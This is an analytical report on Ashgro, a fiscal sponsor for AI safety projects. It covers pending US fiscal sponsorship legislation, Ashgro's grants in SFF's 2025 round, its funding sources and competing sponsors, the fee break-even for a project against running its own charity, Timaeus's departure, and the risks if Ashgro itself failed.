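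Besides the 20% tax on the charity, managers who knowingly agreed to an improper transfer would owe 5%, up to $10,000. If the charity did not correct the transfer in time, it would owe a further 100%, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation. The amendment described in the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of the Chairman’s Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) would soften this slightly by applying the 20% tax only to amounts "knowingly transferred". The Treasury would still have to define discretion and control in later regulations, so Congress would vote on the penalty before knowing exactly which transfers it covered.

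The bill's disclosure requirements seem easier to defend than its penalties, at least for a sponsor like Ashgro. Ashgro needs most of the information anyway to run its projects, and donors currently have no good way to get it.

The House bill was still pending in late October 2026. Senator Tom Cotton has introduced a Senate bill with the same name, the *Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). Charities may be able to lobby on the House bill without using up their normal lobbying allowance because it affects their own powers and duties, according to Adler & Colvin's *H.R. 9721 Fiscal Sponsorship in the Halls of Congress* (2026). If the House bill became law, it would apply to tax years beginning after 31 December 2027. Ashgro's first return under the new rules would be for 2028, and the IRS would receive it in January 2030 if Ashgro filed as late as it did for 2024.

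The Treasury could change Form 990 sooner, because it does not need the bill to do so. In *Treasury Announces Form 990 Transparency Initiative to Expose Hidden Funding*, the U.S. Treasury promised to publish proposed rules for comment first and to consider the burden on charities.

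## Where Ashgro stands between funders and projects

A grant for AI safety work often involves four parties: a donor who supplies the money, an evaluator who recommends where it should go, a charity that receives it, and a project that does the work. Ashgro is usually the charity. It doesn't choose which projects a donor supports, but many of its projects could not accept the donor's money without Ashgro.

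The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) keeps these roles separate in its grant rounds. In the 2025 round, the donor was Jaan Tallinn. Twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, estimated how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant, and Tallinn specified how much to defer to each evaluator. Software combined the estimates into suggested grants, which Tallinn could adjust. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the results, with a receiving charity beside each project.

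### Ashgro in the 2025 SFF round

Ashgro was the receiving charity on eight lines of the list:

| Project | Amount recommended |
|---|---|
| Medronho | $564,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $296,500 (half of $593,000) |
| AI Safety Camp | $200,000 |
| AFFINE, technical research | $165,000 |
| CORAL | $140,000 |
| Alignment Ecosystem Development | $91,000 |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | $79,000 |
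| Catalyze Impact | $74,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,609,500** |

That is 4.7% of the $34.33 million SFF recommended in the round. The other half of the Eisenstat money was for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety organisation.

These are recommendations, and the payments may differ. SFF warns that Tallinn might not complete a grant that is difficult to arrange, and that a project's sponsor may change. AI Safety Camp's $200,000 included a pledge from Tallinn to match, dollar for dollar, up to $110,000 that the camp raised elsewhere by 31 March 2026. But SFF had already awarded about $220,000 of the Ashgro total as Speculation Grants, which it makes before a round finishes.

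At Ashgro's usual rates, its fee on the full $1.6 million would be between $80,000 and $161,000. Ashgro's management costs were about $352,000 in 2024, so the fee would help considerably but could not cover costs of that size alone.

About 70% of the recommended money came from the three recommenders on SFF's Freedom Track, which is for finding ways to keep AI from concentrating power. Those recommenders accounted for 41% of the money recommended across the whole round. SFF changes its recommenders every round, so Ashgro's projects could do much worse in another year even if their work stayed the same.

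More money in the 2025 round would not have helped Ashgro's projects much. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) simulated a budget $15 million larger. Three Ashgro entries would have gained a total of $260,000, or 1.7% of the increase. The figure could be slightly higher, because SFF left out small recommendations.

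The Survival and Flourishing Fund said it planned to announce its 2026 main-round recommendations in September 2026, so the 2025 amounts may already be out of date. It expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its 2026 rounds, including new ones for climate change and animal welfare.

Ashgro refers job applicants to the 2025 list for examples of the projects it hosts, but the list is incomplete. It omits Apart Research and Orthogonal, two of Ashgro's three largest projects in 2024. It includes ALTER, but with ALTER itself as the receiving charity, which fits the view that the Israeli organisation is independent of Ashgro.

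### Other routes for money

Most of the traceable grant money Ashgro received in 2024 came from charities that manage donor-advised funds. Grantable, a grants database, lists $1,176,285 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and $425,582 from Vanguard Charitable, together 63% of the grant money it found for that year. The donors who recommended these grants do not appear in the data, so it is unclear whether any of the money was Tallinn's.

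Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity that has housed several effective altruism projects, gave Ashgro $150,000 in 2023 and $658,705 in 2024 for "research and collaboration on AI alignment". Siviq also lists a $30,000 grant from Ashgro to Effective Ventures in 2024, on behalf of Timaeus. By late 2024, Cause IQ had also found a $455,000 grant from Founders Pledge to Ashgro.

Manifund's legal entity, Manifold for Charity, made five grants to Ashgro in 2023 and 2024, totaling $273,837. The largest was for Timaeus, which credited the grant mainly to four people when it announced its launch in October 2023. One of them, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, was also an adviser to Timaeus. So for this grant, the evaluators were individuals close to the field, and the money went through two charities before reaching the researchers.

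Smaller amounts came from the public through Every.org ($92,898 over the two years), from the Foresight Institute ($59,200) and from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund ($31,495). Ashgro has also invoiced the UK government. The invoices may have been for two research projects that Timaeus had with the UK's AI Security Institute in early 2025, but nothing confirms this.

The grants in Grantable's database account for only 61% of the contributions that Ashgro reported for 2024. The database draws on the returns of US charities, so it would not include gifts from individuals or from most foreign funders. Ashgro may also have recorded some grants in a different year than the funder did.

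### Other sponsors

Ashgro had more grant entries in the 2025 SFF round than any other receiving charity, but the Hack Foundation, which runs the teenage coding network Hack Club, had a larger total for outside projects.

| Receiving charity | Projects, excluding its own general work | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Foundation | AI Policy Institute, Meaning Alignment Institute | $1,784,000 |
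| Ashgro | Seven projects on eight lines | $1,609,500 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Oxford China Policy Lab, ILINA Program, a collaboration with a Berkeley cybersecurity centre | $1,229,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | AI Lab Watch, Missing Measures, and the researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell | $1,197,000 |
| Rethink Priorities | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Centre for AI Security and Access | $897,000 |
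| Convergence Analysis | Modeling Cooperation | $66,000 |

Sponsorship is a sideline for most of these charities. Lightcone runs a conference campus in Berkeley, and its Manifund fundraising page, *Lightcone Infrastructure*, lists sponsorship for "a bunch of young projects" among many other activities. Lightcone also helped SFF build the software for its grant rounds, so it has worked on the evaluation process as well as receiving grants for itself and for others. The four roles therefore do not always belong to four separate parties.

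Convergence Analysis is the closest to Ashgro in scope, though its remit is a little broader. It accepts work on AI safety, AI governance and reducing existential risk, and one of its past or present projects dealt with pandemic defence. Its sponsorship is on a smaller scale. Impala's *Convergence Analysis*, a database entry based on tax filings, lists $113,600 for Modeling Cooperation in 2023.

SparkWell, a programme of the charity Anti Entropy, is designed for projects that intend to leave. It takes them for 6, 12 or 24 months and helps them set up their own entity. According to *Announcing SparkWell*, the fee is 7% of the money a project raises or receives during the programme, and covers bookkeeping, compliance, a company card, mentoring and monthly check-ins. SparkWell's first projects included AI Safety Brazil, but also projects on farmed fish and lung disease. Ashgro charges 5% to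 10%, so a project lead would need a quote to know which is cheaper. Ashgro sets no leaving date in its FAQs, and describes its ideal project as small or possibly temporary.

Impact Ops sells help with finance, recruitment and setting up entities, but unlike these sponsors, it cannot receive a grant for a project. It is easy to confuse with them, partly because one of SparkWell's two managers co-founded it. SparkWell pays Impact Ops to do its bookkeeping.

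Ashgro, Convergence and SparkWell have all invited new projects to get in touch, though only Ashgro's invitation has a reliable date (July 2025). The others in the table were receiving money for outside projects in 2025, but may not have had room for more. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) also advises projects to compare how much control each sponsor keeps over decisions and spending, which a project lead would probably have to ask about directly.

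### Is a sponsor worth its fee?

The usual argument for using a fiscal sponsor is that founding a charity is costly, many projects are too short to justify it, and small teams are better off sharing administration. All three points are reasonable, but they apply to fewer projects than they might seem to.

*How to Accelerate Your New EA Organization with Fiscal Sponsorship*, an EA Forum post, lists what a new charity must do: register, apply for tax exemption, file returns, write policies, and choose systems for payroll and expenses. Its author, who works on the Rethink Priorities team that sells these services, argues that a founder gains more from having adequate systems immediately than from choosing perfect ones.

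A commenter replied that small American groups should consider doing it themselves. A group that expects to receive no more than $50,000 a year can use a shorter application, Form 1023-EZ, and usually gets an answer within a few months. Ashgro's fifteen smaller programmes spent an average of $64,000 in 2024, so several may have been small enough. At an 8% fee, a project with $50,000 a year pays its sponsor $4,000. An American researcher who works alone, has simple accounts and is willing to do the paperwork might well spend less than that. A researcher who also has to pay a colleague in another country would probably want a sponsor.

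SFF also funds companies, which do not need a sponsor. Its 2025 list includes several, such as Augur LLC. Forming a company may suit some research groups, although SFF may invest instead of making a grant, and other funders may require the recipient to be a charity.

Eight of the nine programmes that Ashgro listed for 2023 were still listed in 2024. One year of overlap is limited evidence, but it suggests that a typical Ashgro project lasts longer than a single grant. A project's length also matters less than one might expect, because a charity has running costs every year on top of the one-time cost of setting it up.

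On shared administration, the Rethink Priorities employee imagines an organisation that needs 2,000 hours of operations work a year, split evenly between compliance, finance, human resources and recruiting, and suggests that four part-time specialists would probably do this better than one generalist. That seems right, but it is an argument for outsourcing, since a project with its own charity can buy the same help from Impact Ops or a bookkeeping firm. A project needs a sponsor only if it wants to use an existing legal entity.

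If running a charity costs *C* a year and a sponsor charges a share *f* of income, the two options cost the same when yearly income is *C*/*f*. For example, if *C* is $60,000 and *f* is 8%, they cost the same at a yearly income of $750,000.

| Yearly cost of own charity | Break-even at 5% | Break-even at 8% | Break-even at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $600,000 | $375,000 | $300,000 |
| $60,000 | $1,200,000 | $750,000 | $600,000 |
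| $100,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,250,000 | $1,000,000 |

The sponsor is cheaper than the charity only below the break-even income. The $60,000 is an assumption. By comparison, Ashgro's accounting and legal bills for the entire organisation came to $59,999 in 2024. A charity with one project should pay much less for accounting and legal work, but it would also need someone to run payroll, check expenses and look after a board.

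Setup costs raise the break-even slightly. If they come to $15,000, the break-even at 8% rises from $750,000 to $937,500 when they are spread over one year, or to $787,500 when they are spread over five.

The sum should include only costs that a sponsor would remove. If a project would hire a part-time operations manager with or without a sponsor, and that accounts for half of the $60,000, the break-even at 8% falls to $375,000. Including costs that would remain is probably the easiest mistake for a growing project to make, because Ashgro takes over the accounts but not the work of running a team.

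No Ashgro project spent more than $521,000 in 2024. Even at a 10% fee, the largest would have paid about $52,000, which is less than the assumed $60,000, so no project had clearly outgrown Ashgro based on that year's spending.

### Timaeus leaves

Timaeus started in October 2023 with four people and about $145,000. An 8% fee on that is $11,600, far less than the $60,000 cost of a charity. In 2024 it spent about $500,000 at Ashgro, on which the same rate would be $40,000, still less than a charity would cost.

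By early 2025 Timaeus had eight people and around $2.5 million for the year. Ashgro's fee on that amount would have been $200,000 at 8%, or $125,000 at 5%, the bottom of its range. Unless running its own charity cost more than the fee, Timaeus had a strong financial reason to leave.

Timaeus did leave Ashgro at about this time. Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* lists "Timaeus Research" as the recipient of $1,557,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2025. That might be only the project's name, but SFF's 2025 list has Timaeus Research Inc. as its own receiving charity, for $276,000. The move therefore happened no later than the 2025 round, and possibly before January. Timaeus may have left for the savings, to control its own hiring, or to own its research outright.

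Hoogland and other Timaeus leaders have since announced Resolution, a nonprofit they are founding with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It is unclear what will happen to Timaeus's own new charity. If the team closes it after a few years, the comparison should also include the cost of setting it up and winding it down, though at $2.5 million a year the saving on fees would probably still be larger.

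Ashgro loses fee income when a project grows large enough to leave. Timaeus accounted for 22% of Ashgro's programme spending in 2024. Had it stayed, even a 5% fee on its 2025 budget would have covered more than a third of Ashgro's 2024 management costs. Small projects can't easily replace that income, because a $64,000 project pays at most $6,400, while Ashgro's management costs averaged about $19,500 per programme in 2024. Ashgro therefore depends on mid-sized projects, which pay enough to subsidise the others and aren't yet large enough to leave.

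### What depends on Ashgro

Sponsors, like funders, can affect which projects exist by choosing which ones to accept. With SFF, the sponsor's decision comes first, because an independent researcher must have an agreement with a sponsor before applying. SFF designed its process to favour projects that excite at least one recommender, but a sponsor has reason to be more cautious because its projects share legal risk. An unusual project that would excite a recommender might therefore find no sponsor willing to take the risk.

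Ashgro also has an incentive to accept projects, because it earns a fee on each one. Its published conditions are fairly loose. Its FAQs give no figures on refusals, so it is impossible to tell how many projects it turns away or whether it has kept a promising one from getting money.

Projects can also use other sponsors. Wentworth and Lorell, who work as individual researchers, used Lightcone, and OAISIS used a German whistleblowers' charity. The Open Memetics Institute was among SparkWell's first projects, but SFF's 2025 list names another charity, Sentinel Research, as receiving the institute's money, which suggests that projects can change sponsors or work with two. Still, one commenter on SparkWell's announcement had worried about a shortage of sponsors after FTX collapsed, and another replied by pointing to Ashgro.

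The greater danger is that Ashgro itself fails. If it lost its tax exemption or a court froze its accounts, every hosted project would have trouble at once. Ashgro held $2.9 million of restricted money at the end of 2024, and projects could lose access to their share for months. Salaries would stop. Donors would need a new charity to receive the grants they had promised but not yet paid, and researchers would need new contracts, possibly in several countries.

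The field as a whole would cope, because Ashgro's share of the 2025 SFF round was under 5% and most of the largest recipients had charities of their own. Other sponsors could take some of the stranded projects, but they would all have to assess new projects at the same time, and sponsorship is a minor activity for several of them. The Eisenstat Research Program is better protected than most because it has agreements with two charities. For a project with one employee, a second agreement would probably be more trouble than it is worth.

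AI Safety Support's pause in 2023 is a partial precedent. Its legal entity kept handling other people's grants, but it was still solvent and in good standing. No one has tested how quickly Ashgro's projects could move if Ashgro became insolvent or lost its good standing, and its FAQs do not describe a plan for that. A funder with several grants there could reasonably ask for one.
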